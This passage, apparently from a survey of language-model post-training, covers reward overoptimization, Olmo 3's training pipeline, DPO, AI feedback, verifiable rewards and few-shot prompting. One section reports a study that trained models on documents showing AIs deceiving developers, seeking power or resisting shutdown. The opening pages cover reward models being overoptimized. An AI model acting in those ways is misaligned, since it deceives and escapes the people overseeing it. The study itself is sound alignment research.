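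Random error in the scores would not be enough to make quality fall rather than level off. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise of the same spread (both following a bell curve), then selecting for a proxy score two points higher gains one point of quality on average. The other point is noise, so the average gain is smaller than the score suggests but never negative. A decline therefore requires errors that grow as the model moves towards unusual replies, which is what one would expect of a reward model that has seen only ordinary ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Errors involving length are common. When people edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter in the process, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the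 time, but the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues did so only 63% of the time. A reward model can also pick up labellers' own weaknesses, such as a preference for replies that agree with them.

Some reward model errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every reply by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and optimisation does no damage. Quality usually rises and then falls during optimisation, but the paper cites an analysis in which, depending on the errors, it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

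Reward overoptimization has also appeared in newer kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a written list of criteria for medical answers. The score on a separate, harder medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%.

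Larger reward models help, as Gao's curves would suggest. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise the score by making replies longer, whereas with 72 billion parameters the length stayed much more stable. Accuracy on a test set is a less reliable guide to choosing a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that successful RLHF requires good accuracy but also depends on how well the reward model suits the language model being trained.

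More comparisons help too, but with steeply falling returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with current models: a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derived, and then tested, a rule for the largest possible gain in true reward. It is roughly proportional to

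$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. Allowing the model to move further than $\log M$ therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes data a weak lever, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The measured peaks followed this curve closely, even when a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiment used best-of-n sampling and a direct application of the formula for $\pi^*$ to 8,192 sampled replies per prompt. Neither PPO nor human judges took part.

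Results from PPO on larger models are consistent with this. Hou and colleagues trained models with 9 billion to about 200 billion parameters, using a reward model trained on preferences and on right and wrong answers in mathematics and programming. Performance improved quickly early in training and then barely changed, although the reward kept increasing. With the same reward model, larger language models gained less.

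Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the trained model's latest replies, retrain the reward model, and repeat. This addresses the cause directly, because the reward model is then trained on the unusual replies that the language model has drifted towards. OpenAI did this to a limited extent for InstructGPT, where most comparisons came from SFT models and some from models already trained with PPO. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds on a small model with 410 million parameters, again using a larger model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the newest. Starting a round from the previous round's model often failed to undo early damage. Restarting from the SFT model each time was safer but left less room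 for improvement. For most variants, the gains levelled off after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

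## How a current model goes from base to assistant

OpenAI took GPT-3 through three further steps to make InstructGPT. Developers in 2026 still separate base training from post-training, but each half now has several stages. The best-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, the code and saved copies of the model from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Olmo 3*. The version called Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, goes through six stages:

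| Stage | Amount of data | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.9 trillion tokens (5.5 for the 32B model) | web pages, scientific PDFs, code |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | selected and machine-written text |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens | long documents, mixed with shorter ones |
| SFT | 2.3 million examples | reasoning and answers written by other models |
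| DPO | 200,000 pairs | a strong model's reply set against a weak model's |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | automatic checks, and a language model's scores for chat |

The first three stages all use the next-token loss and together produce the base model. The last three are post-training. It is therefore still fair to outline the process as two stages, but not as "pre-training, then RLHF". Olmo 3 Think has had no RLHF in the strict sense, because no person compares two replies and picks the better one at any stage. Human judgement still influenced the model, since people wrote many of the prompts and the researchers chose between candidate versions partly by trying them out. The models that supplied replies and scores had probably also learned from human preferences.

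Post-training also takes a larger share of the work than it used to. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with roughly 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. Days are only a rough guide to compute, because post-training included repeated trial runs and often used only part of the cluster. The team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

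### Mid-training

Mid-training continues pre-training on a much smaller body of text, which the developers select or generate to strengthen particular abilities. The model still learns by predicting the next token, and nothing scores its output. Web pages and PDFs make up only about a third of Olmo 3's mid-training data. About a fifth is machine-written mathematics, another fifth is code (half of it rewritten by a language model), and 14% is questions and answers generated from Reddit threads, Wikipedia and other web text. The remaining 14% is reasoning traces (the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer) and instructions with replies.

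To choose these sources, the team trained a model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They tested promising sources in full trial runs of 100 billion tokens. They then ran a quick round of SFT on the resulting models to see whether the gains lasted, so they were selecting base-model data partly for how well the model would do after post-training.

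Mid-training uses less than 2% of the tokens, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics tests and from 19.8 to 31.9 on programming tests. The choice of data involves trade-offs. A trial mixture that favoured mathematics, code and reasoning scored higher than the final mixture on mathematics (60.8 against 57.3) but lower on multiple-choice questions outside science (69.6 against 77.4).

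### Fine-tuning on other models' answers

SFT works as it did for InstructGPT, except that models rather than contractors write the demonstrations. For Olmo 3 Think, two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote nearly all of them. Programs removed code that failed its tests and replies that broke the prompt's explicit constraints. The 2.3 million demonstrations cover fewer distinct prompts, because many mathematics problems appear up to sixteen times with different solutions.

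### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning with PPO requires a reward model, a value model and a steady supply of newly written replies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. They start from the formula for $\pi^*$, the best possible model under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

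$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible reply to the prompt $x$. But the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into predicted choices, uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Write $h(y)$ for the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and takes the place of $\pi^*$. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss then gives the DPO loss for a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$:

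$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)$$

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in brackets is $0.1 \times (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14$, and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the next update.

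DPO needs only two models, the one being trained and a frozen reference, and neither generates replies during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

The equivalence to RLHF assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices and that training reaches the optimum. The pairs are fixed in advance, so the model gets no feedback on new kinds of reply it starts to produce during training. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, the probability of the preferred reply can fall, as long as that of the rejected reply falls further. More data doesn't always help. In trials for Olmo 3, scores on a chat test and a logic-puzzle test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the team tuned the number of pairs.

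Each DPO pair for Olmo 3 Think takes its preferred reply from Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its rejected reply from a version with 0.6 billion parameters. Nobody compared the replies, because the researchers assumed that the larger model's was better. A development version of Olmo 3 had an average score of 70.3. Further fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone lowered it to 64.5, whereas DPO, which uses the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, raised it to 72.9.

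### Feedback from an AI

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces human labellers. People write the criteria, and the model applies them to thousands of replies. Developers can then train on the model's choices with the same algorithm as in RLHF, or with DPO.

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without writing out its reasoning first, uses AI feedback in this second way. For part of its preference data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged replies from a range of models. At first, using a newer judge and stronger models did no better than the previous Olmo's data (55.4 against 55.5 on average). The team suspected that nearly all the replies were now good, which left little difference to learn from. When they included replies from weak models in every set and always used the worst reply as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. Adding pairs from the large and small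 Qwen models raised it to 60.4.

AI judges also tend to prefer long replies, as reward models trained on human judgments do. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred reply was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat, the team kept only pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores, but they almost always preferred the shorter answers.

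### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the answer rather than predicting what people would like. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (OLMo Team, 2025) already used RLVR as the last training stage for Olmo 3's predecessor. For a mathematics problem in Olmo 3, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs a set of tests. For instructions with exact constraints, such as a word limit, it checks each constraint and returns 1 only if the reply meets them all.

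The algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which omits PPO's value model. The language model generates several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two replies out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The program drops such groups and samples other prompts to replace them. Generating the replies, which average more than 10,000 tokens, takes about five times as much computing capacity as updating the 32-billion-parameter model.

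Olmo 3's training has no KL penalty, and Ettinger and colleagues report that removing it caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. Training on a narrow reward can make a model worse at other tasks, even though a program that compares numbers is harder to fool than a learned reward model. When the team trained only on instructions with exact constraints, the model got better at these and worse at ordinary chat. Mixing in other kinds of prompt prevented the decline. About a fifth of the prompts in the final mixture are chat. Qwen 3 32B scores each reply to these between 0 and 1, sometimes against a reference answer, so the stage called RLVR partly uses AI feedback.

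The extra 21 days of reinforcement learning raised the score on IFBench, a test of exact constraints, from 47.6 to 68.1, and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 72.5 to 78.1. The score on AlpacaEval, a chat test, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. (Whether RLVR creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is a matter of dispute.)

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

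The Olmo team also skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. For the mathematics version of this model, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, they used 13,300 problems. Competition scores rose steeply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. Demonstrations are therefore not strictly necessary to get from a base model to one that solves problems at length. RL-Zero also keeps far more of the base model's variety than the other versions do, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

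However, the base model had already seen many worked solutions, and these seem to matter. The team compared two early base models with different mid-training data. During reinforcement learning, the one with too little reasoning data did not start writing longer replies, and it did not learn to check its answers or to go back and try another approach.

A further experiment tested whether the base model had memorised the test questions. With some other base models, rewards unrelated to correctness had raised test scores, possibly because the training brought out memorised answers. Random rewards did not improve Olmo 3's score on any test, which suggests that its gains from real rewards did not come from memorised answers. Researchers could search the training data for test questions because the developer had made it public.

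### What other developers disclose

Most developers keep their training data private. According to Barolo, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually share the data's cutoff date, token count or main types of source, but not its detailed composition or how they processed it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often withhold the data too. Some also withhold the base model. Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, one of Olmo 3's closest competitors, only in its post-trained form, so nobody outside the company can measure what post-training changed.

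The methods themselves are less secret. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists several as common at the leading companies, including RLVR, constitutional AI (a form of AI feedback based on written principles) and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. But the list doesn't give the amounts of data, the order of the stages or the share of human judgements, and there is no standard process from which to infer them. Even among open reasoning models, some had only SFT and others had SFT and DPO. Olmo 3 shows what a full process can look like, though at a much smaller scale than the largest models.

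### What "base model" means in 2026

GPT-3 was trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia, whereas Olmo 3's base model was also trained on millions of instructions with suitable replies. Some come from Flan, a collection of instruction tasks like the one used to fine-tune Flan-PaLM. Training on such tasks counted as fine-tuning in 2022, but Flan now makes up 5% of Olmo 3's mid-training data. Ordinary web pages collected after 2022 can also include conversations with chatbots.

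The instruction data and reasoning traces improve the base model. In a trial with the same total number of tokens, including them raised the average across all base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The Olmo 3 base model mainly lacks the chat format. When the team added the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, the model began to print them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, largely because the grading program could no longer read the answers. The team then replaced the markers with blank lines.

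Recent base models have already had some training on instructions, so their ability to answer a plain question is poor evidence that predicting ordinary text is enough to produce an assistant. Comparing a 2026 base model with its post-trained version is also likely to understate the total effect of training on instructions.

### Shaping conduct before post-training

If developers can add abilities during base training, they may also be able to shape a model's conduct then. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most text about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In one version's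 documents the AI acts as its developers would want, and in the other's it deceives them, seeks power or resists being shut down.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The extra documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

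| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to scenarios without matching documents. The evidence that stories of bad AI make models worse is more mixed. Filtering out text about AI helped, but adding bad examples raised the rate by only six points in matching scenarios and not at all in others.

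All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with data modelled on Olmo 3's. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary model. The timing of the good examples made little difference. Adding them only in the last 1% of base training led to a misalignment rate of 15% after post-training, compared with 13% when they were present throughout.

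Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% with good examples throughout training, and to 47% when they came only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this minimal, but accuracy fell by 11 points on two of the tests, one of elementary science and one of everyday physical reasoning. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting well over a long task, and models of this size cannot carry out long tasks. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. More extensive or better-aimed post-training might have eliminated the difference in behaviour between the models. Still, models given identical post-training behaved differently in this experiment,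 so a finished assistant's behaviour can depend partly on the text about AI in its base model's training data.

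## Why instructions replaced examples in the prompt

OpenAI gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the same request in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT started telling the story. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt because it showed the difference well, but they did not select among the replies. Nearly all of InstructGPT's training data was in English, so it had apparently learned to carry out requests in general. (It still often replied in English to instructions in other languages.)

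A GPT-3 user who wanted the story could have put another request and a finished story in the prompt before the request about the frog. After post-training, an instruction alone is enough for most tasks that used to take an instruction plus examples. Examples had mostly pointed GPT-3 to a task it could already do, and an instruction can usually do the same for a post-trained model. This does not imply that the post-trained model knows more, or that examples no longer have any effect.

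A base model could sometimes do a task with only a one-word cue. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 on prompts with and without the word "Answer" at the end. Without it, the share of interpretable replies fell sharply on most datasets. With it, GPT-3 classified film reviews well without any examples. On some tests of marking names or parts of speech, where the answer has an unusual layout, the word was not enough, but GPT-3 succeeded when given three examples.

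### What the labellers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues took test prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and asked labellers to compare replies from InstructGPT and GPT-3. The labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model can hardly have contained more knowledge, so its advantage probably came from attempting what the customer had asked for. The labellers' notes on individual replies fit this explanation, since they show that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits such as a maximum of two paragraphs.

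The researchers also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a fixed text placed before every prompt to make it follow instructions. This reduced InstructGPT's advantage, but the labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two of the researchers competed to write the prefix. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates, and the winner was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a separate set of prompts.

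This was a reasonable way to choose, but four candidates are not many for a model as sensitive to its examples as GPT-3. The prefix was also the same whether the customer wanted a poem, a summary or a classification, whereas the few-shot prompts of Brown and colleagues contained examples of the task they were testing. The 71% therefore comes from comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 plus a good all-purpose prefix. A prompt tailored to each task might have done better.

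The test prompts put GPT-3 at a further disadvantage, because customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Few of these were phrased as instructions, and all were written for a base model, so this comparison also partly answers the objection about tailoring. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. The labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in all these figures, which is that the labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess what each customer wanted.

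### Instruction data without reinforcement learning

RLHF was not the only way to get a model to follow instructions. In 2021, two research groups rewrote existing language-processing datasets as written instructions with answers. They fine-tuned models on these collections, called FLAN and T0, without any reinforcement learning. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) compares the FLAN model with LaMDA-PT, the Google base model from which it was made. These are some of the scores:

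| Test | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage) | 22.7 | 50.2 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 34.9 | 58.9 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33.3 | 54.7 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 95.0 |

FLAN without examples beat the base model with examples on seven of the eight tests in the full comparison. Adding examples to FLAN's prompts raised its score by 12 points on SNLI but by less than three on any other test, and slightly lowered two scores. For standard tests like these, supervised fine-tuning on instructions was enough to make examples mostly unnecessary.

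Fine-tuning on the FLAN and T0 collections was not enough for OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. They rated both versions about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix.

Reinforcement learning cannot fully explain this gap, because both versions also lost to OpenAI's SFT model, which was trained without it. The FLAN version won 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 version won 26.8%. The SFT model was trained on far fewer prompts, but they were much closer to what customers wanted. Customers mostly used the models for writing and brainstorming. Only about 18% of their use was classification and question answering, which are common in research datasets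 because they are easy to score automatically.

### How much reinforcement learning added

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. If the reward model and reinforcement learning had added nothing, the figure would have been about 50%. Ouyang and colleagues ranked the 175-billion-parameter models, from worst to best, as plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, the SFT model, and InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning.

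However, some of the gain behind the 73.4% may come from more data of the right kind, because the later steps also added tens of thousands of customers' prompts. OpenAI did not report an SFT model trained on demonstrations for all those extra prompts, so we can't isolate the effect of the algorithm from this figure.

The models that OpenAI's customers actually used complicate the picture further. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its paid service, and many people assumed that these were the RLHF models from the paper. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement stated that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method. OpenAI later published an index of its models, and Ye and colleagues summarise what it gives for the three main ones:

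| Model | Built on | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | SFT on human demonstrations and on model replies that labellers rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and code | the same |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | reinforcement learning with PPO and a reward model |

Strictly speaking, neither text-davinci-001 nor text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, though many people thought otherwise. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, corrects an earlier post whose author had spent months attributing the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002 to RLHF. According to a commenter there, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that a mix of previously trained models had written the top-rated replies, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, supervised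 fine-tuning on their replies would have passed on some of its effect, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

Among the deployed models, comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closest to showing what reinforcement learning added. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* (2022) tested both on labeling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 91.6% and text-davinci-003 scored 87.2%. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002. It did about as well as text-davinci-002 did with examples, and adding examples lowered its accuracy.

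This is only slight evidence that reinforcement learning completed the change from examples to instructions. The models' few-shot results differ by 11 reviews, and Scale, which sold OpenAI the human feedback, had an interest in the result. Ye and colleagues ran much larger tests, using the three prompts that had worked best for each dataset. They found the two models comparable on most tasks, with text-davinci-003 worse at classifying sentiment. On the Yelp reviews, text-davinci-002 may have done badly because of one unsuitable prompt. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Leike describing text-davinci-003 as scoring higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable". Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to have produced most of the improvement on tests with short, definite answers, while reinforcement learning made a clear difference to how much people liked longer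 replies.

### Worked examples in mathematics

Mathematics used to be a strong case for putting examples in the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, each example includes the steps of its solution as well as the answer, so that the model also writes out steps. Current post-trained models usually do this unprompted. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested whether the examples still help on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They used two general assistants, from Alibaba and Meta, and Mathstral, a model from the French company Mistral tuned for mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent, taking the best result from prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples:

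| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Examples from the dataset | Examples the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's accuracy by nearly ten points. For Qwen, the loss depends on how the researchers extracted the answers. Pushkin and colleagues emphasise a drop from 88.6% to at most 83.4%, but they measured that with a program that looks for the final number after a special marker used in the dataset. When they instead asked the model to restate only its final answer, accuracy with examples was 87.6%. The remaining difference is about 13 problems out of 1,300, too few to show that examples harm Qwen, though they clearly didn't help it. Llama sometimes gives an answer before doing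 any working. Examples raised its accuracy by 13 points, but the single sentence "Let's think step by step" raised it by 14.

The marker also shows how easily one can mistake learning a format for learning mathematics. With one example and the marker-based program, Qwen scored 3.0%, because 96.5% of its replies had no valid answer in the expected place. With sixteen examples it scored 81.1%. Adding a written instruction about the answer format to the one-example prompt raised the score to 83.3%, slightly higher than with sixteen examples.

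Pushkin and colleagues suggest that examples distract a model that already reasons well, because it has to adapt to someone else's style while solving the problem. In support of this, all three models did better with their own solutions as examples than with the dataset's, and Qwen and Llama got their best scores that way.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using more models and a harder test called MATH. Their zero-shot prompts included an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, but common grading programs took the last number in the reply instead of the boxed answer. After they corrected this, zero-shot prompting did as well as or better than eight examples in most cases, however they chose the examples. Solutions written by stronger models made better examples, but even these rarely beat having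 none. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the results of the largest model, which had 72 billion parameters, so it evidently made little use of them.

Older and weaker models did gain from the examples, including LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, which had both been through post-training. A model that has learned to follow instructions can therefore still need worked examples in mathematics. To do without them, it must also be able to produce the steps by itself, and recent models are trained on far more worked solutions.

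Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report results that seem to point the other way. On GSM8K without examples, their post-trained models did worse than the corresponding base models, by 32.67 points for Llama3-70B, and needed eight examples to match or nearly match them. They gave each model 20 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct (pass@20). But the base models had to begin each attempt with a different first token, which guarantees some variety, while the post-trained models sampled at random.

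The size of the gap is also suspicious. It implies that the post-trained Llama3-70B solved only about 58% of the problems in 20 attempts, while in Pushkin and colleagues' tests a related model with 8 billion parameters solved 81% in one attempt when told to think step by step. Grading may explain part of the gap. On another mathematics test, Munjal and colleagues found that changing the grading program reduced the gap between two Qwen models from 10.8 points to 0.8. Their results are a reason to be careful when comparing scores from different procedures, and only weak evidence that post-trained models depend on examples.

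In their tests without examples, the base versions of Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all solved more than 96% of the GSM8K problems within 20 attempts, and adding examples changed the share by less than two percentage points. Recent base models have already seen many instructions and worked solutions, so at least for school mathematics, part of the change from examples to instructions now happens before post-training.

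### Tasks where examples still help

Examples remain useful when an instruction doesn't fully specify the task. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares zero-shot prompts with four-example prompts for sorting texts into categories. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, typically gained only 1 to 3% from the examples. On a news-sorting test, its score rose from 86.7 to 88.1. It gained nearly 4% on detecting sarcasm, probably because people disagree about what counts as sarcastic and the examples show how the dataset's makers judged it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, although its score fell by about 4% on one test of sorting questions by type.

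Examples can help more when the material is unfamiliar. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tests models on images from materials science. On one set of questions, sixteen examples raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, from 52.2% to 73.5%. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-32B got notably worse with examples, and Gemini-1.5-Pro's results were inconsistent. On a broader range of tasks with images, *FewMMBench* (2026) reports that post-trained models gained little or nothing from four or eight examples, while some base models gained more than ten points. Munjal and colleagues found a similar difference between familiar and specialised tasks in their eight base models. On a test of medical calculations, examples added between 9 and 20 points for six of them.

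A model can also learn the wrong pattern from examples. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes a small model that had to answer questions about compass directions with one lower-case word. In several experiments, it learned the format from sixteen examples and its accuracy rose. But in one experiment, all sixteen examples used the same sentence pattern, while the test questions used patterns with the spatial relation reversed. The model applied the shortcut it had learned from the examples, and its accuracy fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. A user who adds examples therefore has to vary everything in them that the model should not copy.

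### When training for instructions damages learning from examples

Post-training might also make examples less useful by weakening the model's ability to learn from them. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) worked out when this happens in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each task is defined by a hidden list of $d$ numbers, $\theta$. The correct answer $y$ for an input $x$ is $\theta^\top x$ (each number in $x$ multiplied by the matching number in $\theta$, then summed) plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A few-shot prompt contains $n$ solved pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a new $x$.

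The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that carries information between positions in a text. Its query-key matrix determines how much weight each position in the prompt gets, and its value matrix determines what information the model takes from each position.

Pre-training covers many random tasks. Without examples, the pre-trained model cannot identify the task, so it always predicts 0. Its average squared error is then $\sigma^2+s$, where $s$ is the variance of the noise-free answers. With enough examples, the error approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible. A few examples can be worse than none. When there is no noise and the inputs vary equally in every direction, the model needs about $d$ examples before they start to help, which is one reason a long list of examples may succeed where a short one fails.

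Fine-tuning then trains the model on a single task, $\theta_0$, with no examples in the prompt. If training can change both matrices, the error on that task falls to $\sigma^2$, because the value matrix now stores $\theta_0$. But the query-key matrix no longer compares the new input with the examples. It gives every position the same weight, so the prediction becomes a plain average:

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{n+1}\left[\theta_0^\top x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_0^\top x_i+\frac{y_i}{w}\right)\right]$$

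Here $w$ is a positive constant that training does not determine. With no examples, the prediction is $\theta_0^\top x$, which is exactly right. With nine examples, the right answer makes up only a tenth of the average, and the rest comes from unrelated inputs. As $n$ grows, the prediction approaches 0 and the error returns to $\sigma^2+s$. Examples therefore harm this model even on the task it was fine-tuned for.

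Fine-tuning does much less damage if it changes only the value matrix and leaves the query-key matrix alone. The error without examples is then $\sigma^2+2s/(d+4)$, and with many examples it can be as low as $\sigma^2+s/(d+4)^2$. For $d=5$, the excess over the minimum is $0.22s$ without examples and $0.012s$ with many. The model gets most of the benefit of fine-tuning and keeps nearly all of its ability to learn from the prompt. Adding few-shot prompts to the fine-tuning data further improves few-shot accuracy on $\theta_0$, but somewhat worsens performance on tasks unlike $\theta_0$.

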